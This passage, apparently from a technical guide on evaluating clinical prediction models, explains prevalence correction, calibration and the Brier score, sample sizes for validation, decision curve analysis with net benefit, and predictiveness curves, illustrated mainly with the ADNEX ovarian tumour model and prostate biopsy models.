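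$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{LR} \times \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

In the clinic, the correct probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{LR} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

A score of 0.80 from a model trained at 50% prevalence corresponds to odds of 4, and the odds of disease in the training data are 1. At a clinic with 5% prevalence, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every score, so it changes the calibration intercept but not the ranking of patients.

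The correction assumes that a given score has the same likelihood ratio in the training data and in the clinic. For this to hold, the ill patients in the training data must resemble those in the clinic, and so must the healthy patients. Training cases from a specialist hospital, where the disease is usually more advanced, would break this assumption.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured what artificial balancing does to real models. They used ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, in which between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases had the outcome. They trained each model on the original data and again after balancing the two groups in three ways:

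- undersampling, which discards patients at random from the larger group;
- oversampling, which duplicates patients from the smaller group;
- SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending the characteristics of similar real ones.

Balancing generally did not improve ranking. The typical change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. Calibration usually got worse, and the Brier score, an error measure where lower is better, typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The main exception for ranking was a model that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but also raised its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

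The published results also make it possible to test the prevalence formula. If balancing changes only the prevalence, a model that was well calibrated before should have an intercept of $\ln[\pi/(1-\pi)]$ afterwards. The table compares this prediction with the intercepts of five of the models:

| Model | Share with outcome | Predicted | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
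| Coronary disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.51 | −1.36 | −2.04 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The formula works well for undersampling, which leaves the remaining patients unchanged, but it can fail badly for oversampling and SMOTE when the model is flexible. With oversampling, it probably fails because flexible models memorise the duplicated patients. SMOTE changes what the ill patients look like, and Andersen and colleagues warn that it can create unrealistic combinations of characteristics. SMOTE can also ruin the slope, which prevalence scaling can't repair. AutoGluon, which combines several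 algorithms, had a slope of 0.98 when trained on the original data and 0.17 after SMOTE.

Andersen and colleagues advise developers to train on the original data and, if they want higher sensitivity, to lower the decision threshold instead of balancing the classes. They tested only balancing to equal proportions, so milder balancing may harm calibration less. They did not examine how well recalibration corrects this harm, but they cite an earlier simulation study in which standard methods could not fully correct it.

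### Recalibration with real patients

If the assumption behind prevalence scaling is doubtful, developers can estimate the correction from patients in the intended setting. Logistic recalibration fits the regression used for the calibration slope and replaces each prediction with the fitted probability. Adjusting only the intercept may be safer when there are few patients. Developers with data from many patients can re-estimate the whole model, as researchers did for the heart-artery model in Innsbruck.

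Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX using the 894 women in transIOTA. The new intercept was 0 and the new slope 1, as they must be when a model is recalibrated and tested on the same women, so these values are not evidence that the corrected model would be well calibrated elsewhere. A company that recalibrates its device on the validation data has changed the device and needs to test it on new patients.

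### The Brier score and proper measures

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is 0. The score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on prevalence. A program that assigns every patient a risk equal to the prevalence has a Brier score of 0.25 when half of patients are ill, but about 0.01 when 1% are. The scaled Brier score therefore measures improvement over such a program, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect predictions. ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133 and a scaled score of 0.47.

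The Brier score is a proper measure, which means that wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. To see why, suppose a patient's true risk is $q$ and the model reports $r$. The expected score is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when $r = q$. If the true risk is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0% gives 0.30.

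Without the square, the expected error is $q(1-r) + (1-q)r$, which for the same patient is 0.42 if the model reports 30% and 0.30 if it reports 0%. Average absolute error is improper for probabilities because a model can lower it by rounding every risk down to 0% or up to 100%. FDA's draft lists it for continuous outputs, where this objection doesn't apply.

A measure is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. The Brier score and the log loss are both strictly proper, and the log loss penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. The AUROC is only semi-proper, which means that wrong probabilities can't score better than the correct ones but can score equally well if they rank patients in the same order.

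Van Calster and colleagues also classify the ECE and ICI as strictly proper. This is hard to accept, because a program that gave every woman in transIOTA a risk of 48.5% would have an ECE of 0 without distinguishing between any of them. Good calibration is useful only if the model also separates ill patients from healthy ones.

Recalibrating ADNEX shows how the choice of measure can change the verdict on a model:

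| Measure | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 370 | 337 |
| AUROC | Semi-proper | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Kappa at 10% cut-off | Improper | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| F1 at 10% cut-off | Improper | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio at 10% cut-off | Improper | 37 | 43 |

Recalibration improved all the strictly proper measures but worsened most of the improper summaries, including accuracy and the Youden index. These fell because they give too much weight to the false alarms that recalibration added at the 10% cut-off. The diagnostic odds ratio, which divides LR+ by LR−, did not worsen.

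Properness matters less for a device that outputs only yes or no, because it gives no probability to assess. Its sensitivity and specificity describe how often its answers are correct. Properness can still matter during development, if a team chooses the hidden cut-off by maximising an improper measure.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Many devices, including Sepsis ImmunoScore, show a score from 0 to 100 that looks like a percentage but isn't one. Dividing such a score by 100 to calculate an O:E ratio or Brier score would test it as a predicted probability, which the company never claimed it was.

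FDA's draft lists the calibration plot for risk scores in general, without distinguishing predicted probabilities from other scores. A company can still plot observed risk against a score that isn't a probability, and the plot will be useful to doctors, but there is no reason to expect it to follow the diagonal.

The company can also convert the score into a probability by fitting a curve to data from patients whose diagnosis is known, and Chen and colleagues cite a method for this. Once the company has frozen the conversion, it can check the calibration on new patients in the usual way.

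### How many patients calibration needs

Assessing calibration usually takes more patients than assessing how well a score ranks them. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. For smaller studies, they consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope. The validation of ADNEX exceeded the minimum, with 434 patients who had the disease and 460 who did not. At a prevalence of 5%, a study would need about 4,000 patients to include 200 with the disease.

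Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, work from the precision that researchers want. For the O:E ratio, the standard error of the logarithm is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{N\pi}}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients and $\pi$ the prevalence. They apply their methods to a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate, as about 43% did. A confidence interval 0.10 wide for the AUROC takes 359 patients. An interval 0.22 wide for the O:E ratio takes 425, and one 0.30 wide for the calibration slope takes 1,056. If only 5% of patients deteriorated, the O:E ratio alone would need about 6,000.

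These sample sizes achieve the target width only on average. The study would need 1,181 patients to have a 90% chance of achieving it for the slope. Sadatsafavi and colleagues settle on 522, enough for 90% assurance on everything except the slope, because more than doubling the study would add little to its expected value for deciding whether to use the model. They also note that with 522 patients, the error in the estimated calibration curve would mostly stay below 10 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a model used at a high threshold, but an error close to 10 points would be far too large for a device like ADNEX, which has a cut-off of 10%.

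All these calculations treat the model as fixed. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026), Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley ask how much the results would vary if the developers had trained the model on a different sample of patients. They built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack using 1,231 patients and tested it on 1,717 others. Its calibration slope was 1.13, with a conventional 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.34. Including uncertainty from the development sample widened the interval to 0.67–1.58. This uncertainty accounted for 78% of the total variance for the slope, but only 12% for the Brier score.

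The conventional interval is the relevant one for a company seeking authorisation for a frozen device, because patients will receive predictions from that exact model. The wider interval matters if the company plans to retrain the model. In this example, a new version trained on a similar number of patients could have quite different calibration, and a larger validation study of the old version would do little to reduce that uncertainty.

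## Risk scores: decision curve analysis and net benefit

ADNEX ranks ovarian tumours well but gives probabilities that are too low, and we can't tell from either fact whether a surgeon should use it. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced a method for answering that question which accounts for the consequences of decisions but needs only the data used to test the model. They started from the risk at which a patient would choose treatment, and argued that we can infer from it how the patient weighs the two possible errors.

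*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what the method adds. Researchers had compared two models for men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein that can signal prostate cancer. One model had an AUROC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUROC of 0.61. A doctor can't tell from these figures which model to use, or whether to use either. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than biopsying every such man, except for the few men who would refuse a biopsy unless their risk of cancer was above 30%.

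### What a decision threshold implies

Let $B$ be the good that treatment does for a patient who has the disease, and $H$ the harm it does to a patient who doesn't. If a patient's risk is $p$, the expected gain from treatment is $pB - (1-p)H$. The decision threshold $t$ is the risk at which this gain is zero, so $tB = (1-t)H$ and

$$\frac{H}{B} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 10%, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Among ten women with a 10% risk of ovarian cancer, one has cancer and nine do not. A surgeon who is only just willing to perform advanced surgery on all ten accepts nine unnecessary operations for one necessary operation.

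The calculation can also run from harms to a threshold. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, estimated how many patients would die or suffer severe complications after each of the four possible results of using ADNEX:

- missed cancer: 95%;
- detected cancer: 15%;
- false alarm: 5%;
- benign tumour correctly left alone: 0%.

Detecting 100 cancers therefore prevents 80 severe outcomes, and 100 false alarms cause five. The threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, which means accepting 16 false alarms for each cancer found.

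A more effective treatment lowers the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of users. Its expected benefit and harm are equal for a patient whose risk of a heart attack is 10%. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, they would be equal at a risk of 5%.

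### Net benefit

Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives at the exchange rate that the threshold implies:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among the 894 women in transIOTA, so its net benefit was

$$\frac{414}{894} - \frac{164}{894} \times \frac{1}{9} = 0.443$$

The analyst compares this with two strategies that need no model. "Treat all" here means advanced surgery for every woman, which gives 434 true positives, 460 false positives and a net benefit of 0.428. "Treat none" has a net benefit of 0. ADNEX has a higher net benefit than both, exceeding "treat all" by 0.0144 before rounding.

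For every 1,000 women, using ADNEX instead of treating everyone would spare 331 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery, but leave 22 women with cancer without the advanced surgery they need. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 22 missed cancers offset 201 of the 331 avoided operations, leaving 130. The model therefore has the same net benefit as a method that spared 130 women in 1,000 from unnecessary advanced surgery and missed no cancers. Dividing 130 by nine gives the equivalent in true positives, 14 per 1,000 women, which is the 0.0144 difference in net benefit. This version is harder to picture because treating everyone already reaches every cancer, so the model cannot add true positives.

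Most of ADNEX's net benefit of 0.443 in transIOTA comes from the high prevalence there. At the imagined clinic where 5% of tumours are malignant, ADNEX would have a net benefit of only 0.010 with the same sensitivity and specificity. Treating everyone there would have a net benefit of −0.056, so the better default would be to treat no one, which has a net benefit of 0. ADNEX's gain over the better default would therefore be 0.010, similar to its gain of 0.014 in transIOTA, even though its net benefit is 44 times as high in transIOTA. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use this gain as their measure of clinical utility.

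When a test is meant to rule disease out, the usual practice is to treat everyone, and it is more natural to count the treatments avoided:

$$\frac{TN}{N} - \frac{FN}{N} \times \frac{1-t}{t}$$

For ADNEX this gives 0.130, the same 130 women per 1,000. Treating everyone now scores 0. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) call this version the net benefit for the untreated. They add it to the ordinary net benefit, which is for the treated, to get an overall net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg recommend reporting avoided treatments when treating everyone is the reference strategy. The choice of version doesn't affect which model ranks highest.

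### Drawing and reading the curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The threshold determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight each false positive gets. Suppose that, in the invented study of 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill, the device reports the correct risk for each of its four groups: 2.4%, 11%, 35% and 67%.

| Threshold | Patients treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit of device | Net benefit of treating everyone |
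|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Everyone | 200 | 800 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 10% | Medium group and above | 190 | 400 | 0.146 | 0.111 |
| 20% | High group and above | 160 | 160 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 50% | Very high group | 100 | 50 | 0.050 | −0.600 |
| 70% | No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.667 |

The line for treating everyone starts at the prevalence, here 20%, and falls to zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The device recommends treating everyone at very low thresholds and no one at very high ones, so it can only help in between. A reader finds the threshold that suits the decision and chooses the strategy with the highest line there.

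For example, *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) tests a model that detects a heart valve with two flaps instead of three. The model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone only when the risk threshold is above about 23%. A doctor who would act at a 15% risk would do slightly better to act on every patient in that group, where the condition was fairly common, than to use the model.

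The plot is useful only if it covers thresholds that doctors might use. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for the highest and lowest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true positive. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report a range of 5% to 40%, based on discussions with clinicians from several countries. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two necessary ones. ADNEX beat both default strategies throughout this range. The researchers advise showing only thresholds within the reasonable range in a published plot.

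The range of thresholds depends on the action, so a company has to state what a positive result should lead to. Doctors will usually order a scan at a lower risk than they would require for surgery. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg stop their curve for prostate biopsy at 20%, because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk of aggressive cancer before accepting a biopsy. Convenience can also influence the choice, and *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that memorable round-number thresholds can expose patients to avoidable risk. The usual threshold for ADNEX is a round 10%, whereas the estimates by Wynants and colleagues point to 6%.

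### Why the Youden index gives the wrong threshold

Choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index amounts to choosing a ratio of harms without asking anyone about harm. Flagging one more patient with risk $p$ raises expected sensitivity in proportion to $p/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence, and lowers expected specificity in proportion to $(1-p)/(1-\pi)$. The index improves whenever

$$\frac{p}{\pi} > \frac{1-p}{1-\pi}$$

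which is true when $p$ is greater than $\pi$. For a well-calibrated model, the best threshold by this rule is therefore the prevalence. A woman with a 20% risk of cancer would get advanced surgery at a clinic where 5% of tumours are malignant but not at one where 49% are, although her risk and the consequences of each error are the same at both.

Wynants and colleagues published ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity at several cut-offs in a dataset where 41% of tumours were malignant. The last column below uses their figures to calculate net benefit for a surgeon who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation:

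| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index | Net benefit at nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.378 |
| 20% | 93% | 80% | 0.73 | 0.368 |
| 31% | 88% | 85% | 0.73 | 0.351 |
| 41% (the prevalence) | 83% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.332 |
| None (treat everyone) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.344 |

The Youden index is higher at cut-offs of 20% and 31% than at 10%, but net benefit falls at each step. Moving the cut-off from 10% to 31% would spare about 90 women in 1,000 from unnecessary surgery and miss 37 more cancers. That is 2.4 operations avoided for each extra missed cancer, but this surgeon would want at least nine. With the cut-off set at the prevalence, using the model is worse for this surgeon than treating everyone.

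The index is also nearly flat between 20% and 41%, so its peak could easily have been elsewhere in another sample of women. Wynants and colleagues make the same objection to any cut-off chosen purely from the data, including the one that minimises the number of errors (31% here). Minimising errors treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

### Standardised net benefit and expected cost

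The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, and a model reaches it by finding every case with no false positives. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the prevalence, so its maximum is always 1. It can be read as sensitivity minus a penalty for false positives. In transIOTA, standardised net benefit was 0.912 for ADNEX and 0.882 for treating everyone.

Chen and colleagues list standardised net benefit among the measures that may help to evaluate a risk score. Standardising makes results easier to compare between populations with different prevalences. Van Calster and colleagues report that decision scientists object to it because prevalence is part of a model's usefulness. A standardised value of 0.5 corresponds to a net benefit of five true positives per 1,000 people if 1% of them are ill, but 250 if half are. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device therefore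 needs the unstandardised net benefit.

Expected cost adds up the errors, each multiplied by its cost:

$$\text{EC} = \frac{FN}{N} \times C_{FN} + \frac{FP}{N} \times C_{FP}$$

If a missed cancer costs nine units and a false alarm one, ADNEX has an expected cost of 0.385 at the 10% cut-off. With the cut-off and costs fixed in this way, expected cost and net benefit always agree on which model is better. For net benefit, the analyst derives the cut-off from the relative harms, so nine to one gives 10%, whereas for expected cost the analyst uses whichever cut-off gives the lowest cost in the data. For ADNEX that was 6%, with a cost of 0.355. Recalibration moved the best cut-off to 15% but left the cost at 0.355, because it does not change the order of the patients.

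Net benefit can therefore detect wrong probabilities, which expected cost can't. This makes it better for a device that shows doctors a probability, because they will compare it with their own threshold. Expected cost suits a device with an adjustable hidden cut-off, as long as the company tests the chosen cut-off on new patients.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show how net benefit is related to the Brier score. They calculate a loss in which the costs of the two errors always add up to two, and set the cut-off from those costs, as net benefit does:

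$$\text{BC}(t) = 2\left[(1-t)\frac{FN}{N} + t\,\frac{FP}{N}\right], \qquad \text{NB}(t) = \pi - \frac{\text{BC}(t)}{2(1-t)}$$

At any single threshold, the model with the lower loss has the higher net benefit. The Brier score is the area under this loss curve over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. It therefore includes thresholds that no doctor would use, such as 80% for ovarian surgery, so the model with the better Brier score can be less useful at the thresholds doctors would use.

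### How miscalibration makes a model harmful

A model is harmful at a threshold if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, reduces this to two conditions that need no weighing of harms:

- the model beats treating no one if, among the patients it calls positive, the share with the disease is above the threshold;
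- it beats treating everyone if, among the patients it calls negative, the share with the disease is below the threshold.

The first condition follows from rewriting net benefit in terms of the PPV and the share of patients called positive, $s$:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{s}{1-t}\,(\text{PPV} - t)$$

Similarly, the second condition is needed because withholding treatment from a group makes sense only if the group's risk is too low to justify treatment. ADNEX meets both conditions at the 10% threshold. Cancer was present in 72% of the women it classified as high risk and 6.3% (20 of 316) of those it classified as low risk. If 32 of those 316 women had had cancer, treating everyone would have been better than using ADNEX.

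Reported risks that are too low can violate the second condition. Suppose the device in the invented study reported risks of 4% for the medium group, 9% for the high group and 30% for the very high group, but the true risks were 11%, 35% and 67%. A doctor with a 10% threshold would treat only the very high group. Of the 850 untreated patients, 100 (11.8%) would be ill. Net benefit would be 0.094, compared with 0.111 for treating everyone. The device's AUROC would still be 0.855.

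Overestimating risk can violate the first condition. If the device reported 65% for the high group, a doctor with a 60% threshold would treat that group and the very high group. Only half of these patients would be ill, and net benefit would be −0.08. Hoessly explains that underestimation is most likely to do harm at thresholds below the prevalence, and overestimation at thresholds above it.

A model with moderate calibration meets both conditions apart from chance variation, because the patients on each side of the threshold have the risks it predicts. Hoessly shows that a model can also meet them without being well calibrated. In the previous section's study of 200 patients, every prediction was off by six percentage points. With a threshold of 50%, 80% of the patients called positive and 20% of those called negative were ill, so the errors did not make the model harmful at that threshold.

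A model that beats both defaults might still do more good with better probabilities. Millard and colleagues propose adding a second curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach through recalibration alone. In their simulated example, the gap between the curves is large for thresholds from 10% to 60%. For ADNEX at nine to one, the expected cost of 0.355 implies a maximum net benefit of 0.446, compared with the actual 0.443. Although there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted, recalibration could add at most about three true positives per 1,000 women at this threshold. Even that is probably optimistic, because it assumes the best cut-off for these particular women.

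### Objections to the method

Thresholds vary between patients. A man with young children may want a biopsy at a 3% risk of aggressive prostate cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may wait for 20%. Defenders of decision curves reply that this is why they draw a curve instead of reporting one number. If a model has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable thresholds, people can choose it without agreeing on a threshold.

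The reply is weaker when two curves cross within the range. Millard and colleagues show that comparing such curves by averaging net benefit over the thresholds is valid only under special assumptions. Net benefit gives every true positive a value of 1, whatever the threshold. But a younger man may have a low threshold because he has more years of life to gain from an early diagnosis, so a true positive is worth more for him. A fair average would need separate weights for younger and older men.

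The basic calculation also leaves out the burden of the test itself. Vickers and Elkin allowed for this from the start with a deduction called test harm. The analyst asks how many patients a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect, and subtracts the reciprocal of that number from the model's net benefit. If a surgeon would test at most 50 women to find one cancer, the deduction is 1/50, or 0.02. This is more than ADNEX's lead of 0.0144 over treating everyone, so the surgeon should not use the model. The break-even point is about 69 women, the reciprocal of 0.0144. ADNEX needs an ultrasound scan and uses a blood marker, and Wynants and colleagues set the harm of the scan at zero because it is so safe. For a model that required a tissue sample, the deduction could determine whether the model is worth using.

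Small differences in net benefit are easy to underrate or overrate. In a hypothetical biopsy study by Vickers and colleagues, the model had a net benefit of 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. At a 10% threshold, this difference of 0.01, which looks trivial on a graph, is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men with no cancers missed. In decision theory, even a tiny gain is worth having once the analysis has counted all the costs. Few decision curve analyses count the time and money needed to install a device, so a very small advantage is a poor reason to buy one.

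Whether to show sampling uncertainty is more contentious. Vickers and colleagues argue that a doctor has to make a decision for each patient, and should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant. They invented a study of 600 patients and a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.76. At a 10% risk threshold, the model's advantage over biopsy for everyone was not quite significant (P = 0.058). A study would need about 12,000 patients to show a significant advantage at a 7.5% threshold, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably be too few. They conclude that demanding significance would keep useful models from patients. They would use uncertainty only to decide whether more research is worthwhile, for example by calculating the probability that the model is the best option.

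Hoessly nevertheless advises showing uncertainty, for example with bootstrap confidence bands. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues had themselves added confidence intervals to the method in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008), and suggested that they might be useful where a result would change well-accepted practice. Authorising a new device is often such a case. Patients lose if a regulator keeps an old practice that is worse. But it is reasonable for a regulator to want evidence that the gain is not due to chance, because a regulator, unlike the doctor, can ask for more data first, and because a new device has costs and risks that net benefit omits.

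A confidence interval should be for the difference in net benefit between strategies. Van Calster and colleagues give ADNEX's net benefit a 95% interval of 0.411 to 0.475, while noting that such intervals contradict the principles of decision analysis. That interval includes 0.428, the net benefit of treating everyone, but this is weak evidence that ADNEX's lead is due to chance, because the two values rise and fall together from sample to sample, as two AUROCs from the same patients do. The interval for the difference, calculated from the counts in transIOTA, runs from about 0.004 to 0.025, so the lead at this threshold is unlikely to be due to chance alone. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, which compares six models for detecting cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, has the same problem. It urges caution about the apparent winner because that model's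 wide confidence band overlaps the other models' curves. Caution may well be right, but the overlap is weak evidence for it because all six models were tested on the same patients.

Net benefit assumes that doctors act on the model's result and that the threshold reflects the true harms of that action. It does not measure whether using the model helped patients. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tests a model that predicts death in hospital among patients in intensive care for brain injury and disease. The model had a higher net benefit than both default strategies across the thresholds examined, yet nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk survived. A 30% risk of death may justify closer monitoring, but it would not justify withdrawing life support. The paper warns against using its threshold to limit treatment, and calls for prospective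 studies that define an action and test whether care guided by the model improves outcomes.

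## Risk scores: predictiveness curves

The predictiveness curve shows how widely a model spreads a population's risks. A model that gives almost everyone a risk close to the average will rarely change what a doctor does. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit at each threshold, but not how many patients have a risk near that threshold. *Evaluating the predictiveness of a continuous marker* (Huang, Pepe and Feng, 2007) proposed the predictiveness curve under that name, although Bura and Gastwirth had described much the same plot in 2001. Researchers can draw the curve for a single biomarker, such as a protein in the blood, or for any model that predicts a probability.

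### Drawing and reading the curve

The analyst lines up the patients from the lowest risk to the highest. The horizontal axis shows a patient's position in the line, $v$, as a share of the population, and the vertical axis shows the risk at that position, $R(v)$. If $F(p)$ is the share of the population with a risk of $p$ or less, then

$$R(v) = F^{-1}(v), \qquad 0 < v < 1$$

The area under the curve is its average height, which is the average risk of all the patients. If the risks are correct, this average equals the prevalence $\pi$:

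$$\int_0^1 R(v)\,dv = \mathbb{E}\left[P(D = 1 \mid Y)\right] = P(D = 1) = \pi$$

Here $Y$ stands for the marker or the model's inputs, and $D = 1$ means the patient has the disease.

For the invented study of 1,000 patients, the curve rises in four steps. Its height is 2% for the lowest 41% of patients, 11% for the next 27%, 35% for the next 17% and 67% for the top 15%. Multiplying each step's width by its unrounded height and adding the products gives 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.20, the prevalence.

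Suppose a doctor would treat patients with a risk of 30% or more and reassure those below 5%. The curve passes 5% at the 41st percentile and 30% at the 68th, so the doctor would reassure 41% of patients and treat 32%, leaving 27% between the two thresholds. A useless marker would give everyone a risk of 20%, so its curve would be flat and all 1,000 patients would fall between the thresholds. The curve of a perfect marker would stay at zero up to the 80th percentile and then jump to 100%.

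The flat line is an important comparison because the thresholds alone can make a marker seem to sort people clearly into risk groups. In a population where 2% of people are ill, a useless marker would give everyone a risk of 2%, so everyone would fall below the 5% threshold and nobody between the two thresholds.

### Adding sensitivity and false positives

Most ROC plots omit the thresholds, so *Integrating the Predictiveness of a Marker with Its Performance as a Classifier* (Pepe, Feng and colleagues, 2008) combines the predictiveness curve with the sensitivity and false positive rate at each risk threshold.

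If the model is well calibrated, both rates can be calculated from areas in the plot. In the invented study, the area under the curve to the right of the 68th percentile is 0.16, which is the share of the population who are ill and have a risk above 30%. Dividing it by the prevalence of 0.20 gives a sensitivity of 80%, and dividing it by the region's width of 0.32 gives a PPV of 50%. The area above the curve in the same region is also 0.16, which is the share of the population who are healthy and have a risk above 30%. Dividing it by the 0.80 of the population who are healthy gives a false positive rate of 20%.

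### A prostate cancer model

Pepe and colleagues applied the method to 5,519 men from the placebo group of a prostate cancer prevention trial. All had a biopsy, and 4.7% had high-grade cancer, the more dangerous kind. The model predicted risk from age, prostate-specific antigen (PSA), the result of a rectal examination and whether the man had had an earlier biopsy. For a 65-year-old with a PSA of 2 ng/ml, a normal examination and no earlier biopsy, the predicted risk is about 4%. With an abnormal examination, it is about 11%.

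For illustration, the researchers supposed that a risk of 20% was high enough to recommend a biopsy and a risk below 2% was low enough to advise against one. They compared the model with PSA alone and with a simulated marker that separated the two groups of men much better:

| | Risk below 2% | Between | Risk 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA alone | 36% | 63% | 1.2% |
| PSA and three other factors | 39% | 59% | 2.2% |
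| Simulated marker | 70% | 23% | 6.3% |

The full model leaves 59% of the men without a clear recommendation. With thresholds of 5% and 10%, the same model would leave only 25% without one. Pepe and colleagues preferred the wider range because people don't usually distinguish between small differences in risk. But a man who would accept a biopsy at any risk above 10% is not undecided, and a decision curve is more directly relevant to him.

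Very few of the men had a predicted risk of 20% or more. If the model's risks are right, the published figures imply that these men had between 9% and 19% of the high-grade cancers, so a doctor who followed the 20% rule would miss more than four out of five of these cancers.

The curve also shows why a strong risk factor may add little to a model. An abnormal rectal examination multiplies the odds of high-grade cancer by about 2.7, but few men had one. Adding the three factors to PSA moved 72 men from a predicted risk below 20% to one above it, nearly always because of the examination. The share of men above 20% rose by slightly less than 72 men would account for, so a few others must have moved down. Comparing two predictiveness curves shows only the net change.

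For the simulated marker, the combined plot gives a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 3.7% at the 20% threshold. Among 1,000 men, 47 of whom have high-grade cancer, doctors would find 28 cancers and do 35 unnecessary biopsies. At this threshold an unnecessary biopsy counts a quarter as much as a cancer found, so the net benefit is about 0.019. To find 95% of the cancers, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2%. Among men whose risk is right at that threshold, they would do about 82 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found.

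The researchers checked calibration by marking the observed cancer rate in each tenth of the men on the same plot. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test gave P = 0.33, and fitting the model on half the data and checking it on the other half gave similar results. The check is weakest at the lowest risks because each tenth contains about 550 men, so a tenth with risks below 2% should have fewer than 11 cancers, too few to measure the rate precisely. Pepe and colleagues acknowledge that the men were trial volunteers, who may differ from the general population.

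### Total gain

Total gain summarises the curve in one number. It is the area between the curve and the flat line of a useless marker:

$$TG = \int_0^1 \left|R(v) - \pi\right| dv$$

A perfect marker has a total gain of $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Dividing total gain by this maximum gives standardised total gain, which runs from 0 to 1. In the invented study, the curve encloses an area of 0.096 below the flat line and 0.096 above it. These areas are always equal if the average predicted risk equals the prevalence. Total gain is their sum, 0.192, and the maximum is 0.32, so standardised total gain is 0.60.

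Gleiss (2025) explains in *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* that standardised total gain equals the Youden index when the cut-off is set at the prevalence. In the invented study, sensitivity and specificity are both 80% at that cut-off, which again gives 0.60. Standardised total gain therefore has the same fault as the Youden index, because it also weighs errors by prevalence.

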